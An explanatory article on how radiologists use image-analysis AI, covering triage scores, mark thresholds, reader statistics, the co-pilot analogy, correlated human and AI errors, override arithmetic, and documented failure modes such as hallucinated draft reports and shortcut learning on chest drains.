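# Radiologists and image-analysis AI: recognising its errors, redirecting it and overriding it

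## Reading scans with AI and the comparison with a co-pilot

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They record their findings in a signed report that other doctors act on. Many now use software that analyses the same image and produces its own result, such as an outline around a suspicious spot, a probability of cancer or a few paragraphs of draft text. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared about 1,400 products containing AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

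Co-piloting is one idea of how radiologists and AI should work together. The AI contributes findings, and the radiologist stays in charge and can direct or overrule it. Advocates expect the joint diagnosis to be more reliable than either's alone. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the software displays and when.

### From the X-ray room to the signed report

When a patient arrives in an emergency department short of breath, a technologist may take a chest X-ray. The image goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which radiologists use to store and view scans, and joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting to be read. At the hospital studied in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, every chest X-ray since March 2020 has also gone through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that searches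 for eight kinds of abnormality, including nodules, fluid around the lung and pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the chest and collapsed the lung). The program computes an abnormality score from 0 to 100% for each kind, and the highest score appears in a column of the worklist.

AI first affects the case through that column, because a radiologist can sort by it and open the likeliest emergencies first. Some products do nothing else. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines triage software as a device that prioritises or flags urgent images and gives the user no other information from its analysis. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital where reordering the queue cut the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans showing a clot in the lung's arteries. It also cites a simulation in which the average wait for pneumothorax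 fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, although the longest wait could grow unless the system had a safeguard. In any reordered queue, an urgent case with a low score slips back as others move up.

Then the radiologist opens the image. At the Lunit hospital, the radiologist scrolls once past the original to see the AI result, a second image with a contour around each region that scores above 15%. These contours are AI marks, which come in several forms. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* describes two for the same software: a heat map that runs from blue for low confidence to red for high, and a plain closed line.

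In the last step, the radiologist compares the image with older ones, considers the patient's history, writes up the findings in a report and signs it. AI can be used here too. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes a draft report for the radiologist to correct.

A screening mammogram follows a similar route but involves more people. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) describe the German programme, in which two physicians read each examination independently. Up to a quarter of all examinations then go to a conference, where a third physician helps decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Each examination consists of four views, two of each breast. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* explains how the commercial program Transpara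 scores them. It gives every suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, then uses a look-up table to convert the highest score across all views into a single score from 1 to 10. The maker calibrates the 10-point scale so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* classes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated.

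### How a score becomes a mark

These programs are neural networks, made up of many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings the developer tunes on images with known answers. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* describes an earlier version of the Lunit software. The X-ray passes through 34 layers that turn raw pixels into more abstract features, and a last stage turns those features into a map for each type of finding. During training, the developer penalised errors both pixel by pixel and on the image as a whole. The software produces a heat map and a percentage rather than a yes-or-no answer.

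The maker sets a threshold, and the software shows a mark only where the percentage reaches it. Lunit's threshold is 15%, at which the program caught 95% of the abnormal cases in internal tests. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more disease. Another chest X-ray product, hChestXR, uses a threshold of 50 on a scale of 1 to 100, and *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* reports that scores of 50 or less could not be retrieved. A suspected nodule that scores 49 therefore looks the same on the screen as a clear lung.

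The right threshold also depends on the job. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* used Lunit's program to set aside healthy X-rays, a job its maker had not designed it for. The researchers defined "normality" as 100 minus the highest abnormality score, so an X-ray whose worst finding scores 12 has a normality of 88. They tested two cut-offs, the maker's default and a more conservative one.

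AI software can give an examination a high score even when it misses the cancer, as one mammogram from Kerschke and colleagues shows. The woman had an invasive cancer on the outer side of her right breast, which Transpara did not score. It rated the whole examination 9 out of 10 because of calcium specks it had marked elsewhere, which turned out to be benign. Judged by examination scores alone, this would count as a success for the software, but a radiologist who followed the mark would have looked in the wrong place.

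### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The two possible mistakes in a yes-or-no reading are false negatives, where the reader misses a disease, and false positives, where the reader calls a healthy case diseased. The table uses figures from the German programme, where physicians recall 41 of every 1,000 women screened and find cancer in 6 of those 41. It also assumes, to complete the arithmetic, that they miss 2 further cancers.

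| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 957 | 959 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative, here 957 of 992, or 96.5%. Positive predictive value is the probability that a recalled woman has cancer, here 6 of 41, or about 15%.

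When disease is rare, a small change in specificity can greatly change the positive predictive value. Kerschke and colleagues note that Dutch screening recalls only 21 women in 1,000 and finds a comparable number of cancers. Applying that recall rate to the table would raise specificity by two percentage points, to 98.5%, and nearly double the positive predictive value, to 29%.

The share of diseased cases matters just as much. Suppose half of the 1,000 women had cancer and the readers kept the same sensitivity and specificity. They would recall 375 women with cancer and about 18 without, and the predictive value would be 95%. Much of the evidence on AI in radiology comes from reader studies, experiments in which radiologists read a fixed set of past cases under different conditions. Researchers usually include a high share of diseased cases so that the set stays a manageable size. The FDA's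 *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks images, permits this but warns that it will probably change how the readers perform.

### When the radiologist sees the output

Software used as a second reader shows its marks only after the radiologist has finished an ordinary reading. In concurrent reading, the marks are available throughout. The FDA guidance treats these as separate uses and describes a different test for each. In the second-reader test, the radiologist reads each case unaided and sees the marks immediately afterwards. In the concurrent test, the aided and unaided readings take place in separate sessions at least four weeks apart, so that memory of the cases can fade.

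The order matters because a radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the software's can compare the two. Reading the scan first also adds a step to every case. Showing the AI's marks from the start avoids that step, but the marks may steer the search and leave more room for automation bias, the habit of giving an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves. The distinction is less clear in real hospitals. Where the AI result is one scroll away, as with the Lunit installation, each doctor decides when to look at it, so two colleagues may use the same product in different ways.

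Some systems read part of the caseload alone. Healthcare in Europe describes ChestLink, a European-approved product that identifies normal chest X-rays, with a stated precision of 99.9%, so that radiologists can spend their time on the rest. In mammography, a milder version replaces one of the two human readers with software when the examination score is low. A rule that sends each case to the AI, the radiologist or both is called deferral. The co-pilot comparison does not fit cases that go to the software alone, because no radiologist is there to disagree with it.

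### What is in use in 2026

In the Radiological Society of North America article *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, divides current products into two types. Conventional vision models detect, classify or outline particular abnormalities and leave the report to the radiologist. Generative models write a preliminary report for the radiologist to review and sign.

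New marking tools keep arriving, now built on newer kinds of AI model. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray detector that DeepHealth built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

Software that drafts a report directly from the image is at an earlier stage with the US regulator. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to Aidoc's First Read (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026) and to a similar product from Harrison.ai. The company's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), calls the product investigational and says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever reached the market.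 It also reports a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%.

Other companies sell software that helps write the report. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, drafts reports from the findings of whichever AI models a practice already uses, according to *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Rad AI projects that its reporting software will reach a fifth of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

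The quality of drafts varies widely. Hong compared four generative models and found that 28% to 67% of their reports were acceptable, depending on the model. Between 5% and 55% contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the model's input, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place. She also points out that correcting a bad draft can take more effort than writing a report from scratch.

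### The comparison with a co-pilot

AI assistants were already being called "co-pilots" when two Microsoft researchers, Sellen and Horvitz (2023), examined what the name implies in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They emphasised one implication above the others: "the co-pilot is not the pilot." The pilot makes the critical decisions, answers for the flight, and assigns tasks to the co-pilot and takes them back. The pilot also has a wider awareness, of which the co-pilot's contribution is only a part. The co-pilot has skills that complement the pilot's, converses fluently and can step in as a back-up.

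The comparison with a co-pilot is based partly on aviation's record of trouble with automation. It covers four problems, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. People are poor at watching for rare events, and even motivated observers become less attentive after about half an hour. People who have not been actively controlling a system take over badly when something goes wrong. Without practice, operators lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Crews also trust the machine too much. To address the loss of skills, airlines use simulators in which instructors introduce faults, so that pilots practise diagnosing a failure as well as flying by hand.

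Much of this applies to radiology. The radiologist signs the report, with the legal duties that go with a signature, and usually has more information than the AI. The version of Lunit's program in the study of normal X-rays does not use earlier X-rays or side views, and according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, Transpara 1.7.1 does not use earlier mammograms. The radiologist has all of these, plus the referring doctor's reason for ordering the scan. This advantage is shrinking, though. Harrison.ai's drafting software uses prior images, prior reports and the clinical history.

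The comparison is weakest when it comes to conversation. A first officer who is uneasy about the approach can tell the captain why, and the captain can ask questions. Most imaging software gives only a contour and a number. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told Knowable Magazine that this leaves the radiologist wondering whether the marked spot is really an abnormality or whether the AI has picked up something that the human eye misses. The threshold makes matters worse. Sellen and Horvitz recall the Tenerife disaster of 1977, in which junior crew hesitated to challenge their captain. Similarly, a product that withholds every score of 50 or less is designed not to alert the radiologist to lower-scoring findings.

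The co-pilot comparison also fits poorly when it comes to assigning and withdrawing tasks. The typical program runs on every image, searches for a fixed list of findings and applies the cut-off set by its maker. The radiologist can ignore the program's output but can seldom give the program a different task.

Another objection is to the hierarchy itself, which puts the human in command. Sellen and Horvitz concede that human oversight does not always produce better outcomes, and that the machine may be more accurate on some diagnostic tasks. They defend human command mainly on grounds of accountability. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, went much further in a debate that Klenske reported in December 2025, arguing that software can already handle chest X-rays by itself and that having a radiologist check every one defeats the purpose of using AI.

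Warren Gefter, Jha's opponent in that debate, is the lead author of a proposal close to co-piloting. In the editorial *Human-AI Symbiosis*, Gefter, Prokop and colleagues (2024) imagine the radiologist in a "reimagined diagnostic cockpit". Several of their requirements, as summarised in AuntMinnie's *Is human-AI ‘symbiosis’ the path forward in chest radiography?*, would address weaknesses in the co-pilot comparison. The software would show clues to the basis of each result and a confidence level. It would alert the radiologist when its confidence is low or when the radiologist seems to have erred, and it would let the radiologist correct a wrong result on the spot. They predict in the editorial that this partnership would outperform either the radiologist or the software alone.

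### Three skills that often go under one name

Discussions of co-piloting tend to treat recognising the AI's errors, redirecting its review and overriding its answer as one skill, though these abilities demand quite different things of the radiologist.

An error mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, with a cause and conditions under which it appears. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that errs on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. A radiologist can use that fact only if the maker has found and disclosed the weakness, and the radiologist has learned about it and spots the motion on the scan at hand. For software that rates lesions as suspicious for cancer, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, part of the US federal device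 regulations, requires labelling that describes situations in which the device may fail. But in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training on AI, and 11% had received a lot. Kottler doubts that anyone can memorise the quirks of a dozen products, and wants each result to come with its own confidence estimate.

Redirecting the AI means giving it new input on a case, such as a region, a click or a corrected description, so that it analyses the image again. Many products cannot accept such input, and the radiologist must already suspect something to provide it. Transpara offers a limited version, in which a reader can click on an unmarked spot to request its score. Kerschke and colleagues, some of whom worked for the maker, tried this on 295 cancers that German readers had recalled. The program had marked 223 of them unprompted.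 Of the other 72, a click produced a score for 55 and nothing for 17. Those 55 received a score only because a human had already found them. A score alone was also weak evidence of cancer, since in 62% of the recalled women at least one benign lesion received one.

An override is a final diagnosis that contradicts the AI's output. The radiologist either dismisses a mark or reports disease where the software marked nothing. This requires little more from the software than an edit function and a human signature at the end. The radiologist needs an opinion formed independently of the output and some reason to prefer it. Kottler suggests monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, and talking to anyone who accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is right 95% of the time. The agreement rate can reveal blind acceptance, but not whether an override was correct. On yes-or-no questions,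 a radiologist who overrules that tool five times in 100 gets all 100 answers right if the tool was wrong in those five cases, but only 90 if it was right in them.

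## Theory: when two imperfect readers are more reliable than one

The case for pairing a radiologist with AI begins with the arithmetic engineers use for back-up systems. Suppose each searches the image, and an alarm from either is enough to send the patient for further tests. The pair then overlooks a disease only if both miss it. Two mediocre readers can therefore make a good pair if they seldom miss disease in the same patients.

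Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies this arithmetic to AI safety in general. A study testing hazard recognition in scientific laboratories had called current models unsafe because they did not exceed 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that such a model would work beside a person, so safety depends on the hazards that both miss. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If the researcher is exhausted and spots only half, the same AI cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%.

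The calculation isn't specific to laboratories, but it assumes that the AI is no more likely to miss the hazards the person missed than any others. Radpour writes of "weakly correlated" errors but multiplies the two miss rates, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Even a weak correlation makes a large difference to the result.

### The chance that both miss

The general formula, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use in their proofs, has a second term:

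P(both miss) = mH·mA + ρ·√(mH(1 − mH)·mA(1 − mA))

Here mH and mA are the shares of diseased cases that the radiologist and the AI miss. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 when the misses are independent and positive when they tend to fall on the same patients. The first term is the product of mH and mA. The second term adds the extra overlap between their misses, and its square root measures how much the two readers' results vary from case to case.

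Take a radiologist who misses 20% of diseased cases and an AI that misses 10%. As a pair, they miss only the cases that both miss, which is 2% if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, this adds 0.3 × 0.12, or 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 5.6%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the pair then misses 56 instead of 20, still well below the radiologist's 200 or the AI's 100. The pair's advantage over the AI alone disappears at a ρ of about 0.67, the highest value that these miss rates allow, because the radiologist then misses every case that the AI misses.

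When errors are rare, even a slight correlation between them has a large proportional effect on how often both readers err. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, imagine an audit of 1,000 cases in which the clinician errs in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases. In the example, both err in 1.5%, about twice as many, although the correlation (ρ) is only about 0.10.

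The formula also holds only if somebody acts on the AI's alarm. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied an early program that marked suspicious features on mammograms. They split the reader's job into noticing a feature and deciding whether it is cancer. The back-up arithmetic applies to the first step, because either the reader or the program can notice a feature, but only the reader makes the decision. Suppose the two together fail to notice 2% of cancers, and the reader wrongly dismisses a tenth of the rest. The total missed is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, and the reader, the program or both had noticed most of those cancers.

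### The price in false alarms

Recalling a patient when either reader raises an alarm catches more disease but also produces more false alarms, because each reader's false alarms lead to recalls. If both readers must agree before a patient is recalled, most false alarms are removed, but any diseased case that either reader misses is missed. The table extends the example by assuming that the radiologist wrongly calls 5% of healthy cases diseased and the AI 10%. For healthy cases, ρ is the correlation between the two readers' false alarms.

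| Alarm required from | Misses, ρ = 0 | Misses, ρ = 0.3 | False positives, ρ = 0 | False positives, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| AI alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Either | 2% | 5.6% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Both | 28% | 24.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

False positives matter a great deal in screening because nearly everyone screened is healthy. Among 992 healthy women, the either-alarm rule would produce about 144 needless recalls at ρ = 0, compared with about 50 for the radiologist alone.

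Correlated misses weaken the either-alarm rule but help the both-agree rule, because readers who miss the same cancers also find the same ones. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, prove a general version of this for readers who give scores. They then recalculated past mammogram readings as if an AI had first cleared the low-scoring cases. In a Swedish set with 873 cancers, an AI that cleared half of the healthy women would have lowered the radiologists' sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast-density group, while raising specificity from about 89% to about 94%. In an American set, a weaker AI at a similar setting would have lowered sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7% and raised specificity from 76.8% to 88.2%. Both calculations assume that radiologists would read the remaining cases exactly as before, which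 Mastrianni and colleagues think unlikely.

Both rules trade one kind of error for the other. To be more accurate overall, the pair needs a way to tell who is right when they disagree. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives the average of the two accuracies, so a reader who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time would score 85%, less than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues consider every rule based on the two answers and the confidence in each. In their model, no such rule can beat the better member above a certain ρ, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases in which both are guessing. Their simple formula for that limit holds only near coin-toss accuracy, so it gives no usable number for radiology. Their proof also doesn't cover discussion that produces a new answer, which is roughly what redirecting an AI is meant to do.

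### Overriding as a filter

In co-piloting, the radiologist settles the disagreements. An override then works as a filter on the AI's answers, and its value depends on what the filter lets through. Let a be the AI's accuracy, o the share of its wrong answers that the radiologist overrides, and r the share of its right answers that the radiologist overrides. On yes-or-no questions,

team accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)o

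Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the radiologist corrects half of its 100 errors. The team then beats the AI alone only if the radiologist spoils fewer than 50 of the 900 right answers, or about 5.6%. In general, the share of right answers the radiologist spoils, r, must stay below o(1 − a)/a, where a is the AI's accuracy and o is the share of its errors the radiologist corrects. This is equivalent to more than half of all overrides being right.

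The limit on r falls as the AI improves, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the radiologist still catches half of the errors, the limit falls to 2.6% for an AI that is right 95% of the time and to 0.5% for one that is right 99% of the time. The rate o could well fall too, if the errors that remain after each upgrade are the subtle ones.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence although it draws partly on what they already know. When the person and the AI share little information, even a weak AI's advice helps. When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse because they count the same evidence twice, and only a stronger AI helps. When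 they share a great deal, giving people AI advice is never the best arrangement. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving while people's use of it does not.

Accuracy is a crude measure here because it counts a needless recall and a missed cancer as equal errors. If a radiologist overrides the AI to recall 12 women and finds cancer in two, the team's accuracy falls because ten of the overrides were wrong. Yet the German screening programme already accepts a similar ratio, recalling 41 women to find 6 cancers. It would be fairer to apply the formula separately to diseased and healthy cases, using the AI's sensitivity as *a* for the first and its specificity for the second, and then decide how many false alarms to accept for each cancer detected.

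Outside radiology, at least, people are poor at judging when to accept an AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of decisions, including diagnoses of skin lesions and colonoscopies. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases it rightly contradicted a person's first judgement, and the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% it contradicted a correct judgement, and the person held firm 80% of the time. Per 100 cases, people therefore overrode the AI wrongly about 14 times and rightly about 10 times. On these averages, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer in every disagreement, though the averages also cover tasks far from medicine, such as spotting deepfakes.

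Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made the same calculation for people who check the work of AI systems. Across 3,957 questions, panels of three people corrected the AI's answer on 12.7% and were wrong on another 15.5% that the AI had right. Always choosing the correct side when they disagreed would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, but the automatic selection rules that the researchers tried achieved little of this gain.

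### How independent the errors are

Radpour argues that human and AI errors have different causes because people tire, develop tunnel vision and get used to small deviations, while software does not. This is persuasive for lapses of attention, such as when a radiologist overlooks a plain nodule at the end of a shift. It is less persuasive when the image itself is difficult, because both readers work from the same one. Mastrianni and colleagues measured how well each reader separated cancers from healthy cases in the Swedish mammograms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI's score fell from 0.953 for the least dense breasts to 0.859 for the densest, and the radiologists' score fell from 0.924 to 0.783.

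Hard cases make two readers' misses correlated even if the readers never communicate. In an example with the same overall miss rates, 20% for the radiologist and 10% for the AI, a fifth of the cancers are hard. The radiologist misses 10% of the easy cancers and 60% of the hard ones, while the AI misses 5% and 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the pair misses 4% of all cancers, double the 2% predicted by multiplying the overall rates, and nine-tenths of those missed cancers are hard ones. Strigini and colleagues express the excess as a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are difficult for the program are also difficult for the reader. Software engineers met the same problem in a 1980s experiment that Amoei and colleagues recall. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and in a million tests of each version, the versions failed together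 much more often than independence would predict.

Measurements from radiology suggest a partial overlap between the two readers. Mastrianni and colleagues found correlations between radiologists' and AI scores of 0.40, 0.67 and 0.45 for diseased cases in three mammography datasets, and of 0.09, 0.07 and 0.29 for healthy ones. Models that assumed no correlation fitted the data less well. These correlations are between two scores, or between a score and a yes-or-no recall decision, so they cannot be used as ρ in the formula for joint misses, but they make it hard to defend setting ρ to zero.

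Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian cancers, each preceded by a screening examination that two radiologists had called normal. A panel judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and missed. The better of two AI models found 83.0% of these missed cancers and 89.5% of the others. If the AI's errors had been independent of the radiologists', the two figures would have been equal. Still, the AI found most of the cancers that both radiologists had missed, which is a strong argument for adding it.

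*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) compared AI-written chest X-ray reports with human ones. Among cases where at least one report contained an error, only one report was wrong in 73% of cases in one dataset and 79% in another. These percentages don't show how correlated the errors were unless the error rates are also known. With error rates of 20% and 10%, only one report would be wrong in 93% of such cases if errors were independent, and in 77% if their correlation (ρ) were 0.3. With error rates of 35% each, independent errors would give 79%.

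The assumption that the two readers' errors are independent is weakest once the radiologist has seen the AI's answer, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong answer shares the AI's error. Radpour concedes that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. Shi and colleagues found evidence against this. On questions that one AI model got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw its suggested answers were right 20.6% of the time. However, the study did not assign people to conditions in a way that could prove the suggestions caused the difference, and the tasks were not medical. Even a human second reader's decisions depend on who read first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, final decisions were 85.0% accurate after a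 radiologist's first reading and 80.8% after the AI's, though the AI was also the less accurate first reader.

A clinician's opinion can also influence the AI's, which matters when a radiologist tries to redirect it. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of a language model in which researchers later examined 58 cases. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A radiologist who gives an AI an opinion and asks it to look again may therefore get the same opinion back and mistake it for confirmation.

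### Treating the pair as one system

One reply to these criticisms is that independence between a person and a program should be built into the way they work together, not assumed. Strigini and colleagues treat the reader and the aid as a single system whose parts affect each other. Their more general model replaces the two parallel readers with separate failure rates for the reader when the aid succeeds and when it fails.

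Their worked example uses invented numbers of a realistic size. Nine-tenths of cancers are easy and the rest are difficult. The aid fails on 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the aid succeeds and 18% when it fails. They miss 40% of difficult cancers when it succeeds and 90% when it fails. Together, the readers and the aid miss 18.9% of all cancers. A tenfold cut in the aid's failures on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. A perfect aid would still leave 16.6%, because readers would continue to miss cancers that it had correctly marked. A developer who wants to improve the joint result should therefore improve the aid where readers depend on it most. The remaining gains have to come from changing what readers do with its output.

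The working procedure also needs to be designed. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and a second clinician to judge disagreements independently. They also propose that each hospital count shared errors on its own cases before adopting a tool and repeat the count afterwards, because an upgrade can make the AI more accurate on average while moving its errors onto cases where clinicians also fail. The count needs many cases. They suggest allowing shared errors up to 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Under that limit, a clinician and an AI whose errors are truly independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

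Berger and colleagues tested a similar procedure by recombining answers that people had given without AI advice. If the first person and the AI agreed, their answer stood, and if not, a second person broke the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, a heavy demand on a department short of radiologists. It also takes the final decision away from the first reader, who would keep it under co-piloting. The gain in accuracy came entirely from cases where the AI was right. Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice.

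## Tests of the AI alone: how image analysis goes wrong

A radiologist can catch an AI's error only if there is some sign of it in the image or in the software's record on similar patients. To learn when the software makes errors, researchers test it without radiologists on stored images with known diagnoses. Older tests mostly counted correct answers. Newer ones also alter the image and check whether the answer changes, and some have revealed problems.

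The known diagnosis may also be unreliable, because in many chest X-ray collections it comes from one radiologist's original report. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries talked through 50,312 chest X-rays, many of which several people read independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the readers scored 0.92 for pneumothorax but only 0.30 for pneumonia. An AI marked wrong on pneumonia because it disagrees with one radiologist's report may therefore agree with many other radiologists.

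### How common the disease is

Predictive value depends on how common the disease is, so the same tool, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, can produce mostly false alarms in one clinic and mostly true ones in another.

| | Screening, 1% ill | Emergency department, 20% ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9 | 180 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 69% |
| Ill people missed | 1 | 20 |
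| Share of cleared people who are ill | 0.1% | 2.7% |

A radiologist who moves from the emergency department to screening should trust a positive result from the same AI much less and a negative result somewhat more. The image does not show which column applies, but the radiologist usually knows where the patient came from.

*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three commercial products on X-rays from health screening. All three found more of the suspected lung cancers than the human first readers had. They also produced 65 to 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, depending on the product, compared with 2 for the first readers.

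### Small, faint and rare findings

The table assumes that sensitivity is 90% in both settings. This assumption favours the software, because screening looks for disease early, when it is small and faint. A faint lesion produces a weaker signal, so its score may stay below the maker's threshold. In the same test of three products, detection fell as lesions became harder to see, most steeply among the faintest.

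Size has a similar effect in mammography. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared cancers that only the AI missed with cancers that only people missed. The median size was 9 mm for the AI's misses and 21 mm for the human misses. The human misses looked more suspicious and often contained calcium specks, so the readers had probably overlooked them. The AI's misses were more often classification errors, in which it scored the lesion too low for recall, sometimes only just. If a product hides low scores, the radiologist can't see that a lesion came close to being recalled.

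Errors on rare findings have a different cause, a shortage of training examples. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) report this problem in their own small model, MedScope-4B. Its first stage of training included only four images of pneumothorax, and most of the training questions that named the condition had the answer "absent". When they later showed the model X-rays of 100 new patients with pneumothorax, it answered "absent" every time. They then added X-rays from 150 patients with the condition and 150 without. The retrained model found 53 of the 100 cases and raised 5 false alarms on 100 X-rays without pneumothorax. Its score on the main test hardly changed, so that score had not revealed the problem, and no single answer would have revealed it either, because a wrong "absent" looks the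 same as a correct one.

General-purpose chatbots have been catching up on difficult cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 hard cases to radiologists, trainees and five AI models. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Three months later, the same group reported 51% for a newer model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

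Their second version, with 200 cases and 16 models, also tests whether a model's confidence helps predict its errors. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model came close to the radiologists on accuracy. On the confidence-weighted score, the best model got 758 of 2,000 points and the radiologists got 988.7. Several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. This weakens the case for Kottler's proposal that each result should carry its own confidence estimate, at least until the estimates improve.

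Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases and reported that the models stopped reading an image after the first finding. Models from different companies also missed the same things, so a second AI might not help much. The study is small, and one of its authors works for a company that invites AI developers to test against its unreleased cases. Still, if an AI draft lists only one abnormality on a complicated scan, the radiologist has good reason to keep looking.

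### Cues that have nothing to do with disease

A neural network learns to match the labels in its training data, and it can use any pattern that predicts them. If one hospital treats sicker patients and prints its own lettering in the corner of each X-ray, the network can use the lettering to predict pneumonia. Researchers call reliance on such patterns shortcut learning. Gurram and colleagues cite audits, from Zech and colleagues in 2018 to DeGrave and colleagues in 2021, in which image classifiers relied on the hospital of origin or on skin markings instead of signs of disease.

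Chest drains are the clearest example. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so an X-ray that shows one usually comes from a patient whose pneumothorax doctors have already found. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a standard network on a public collection and scored it separately on X-rays with and without drains. The network scored 0.940 on X-rays with a drain, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.770 on those without a drain, which come from the patients who most need the software.

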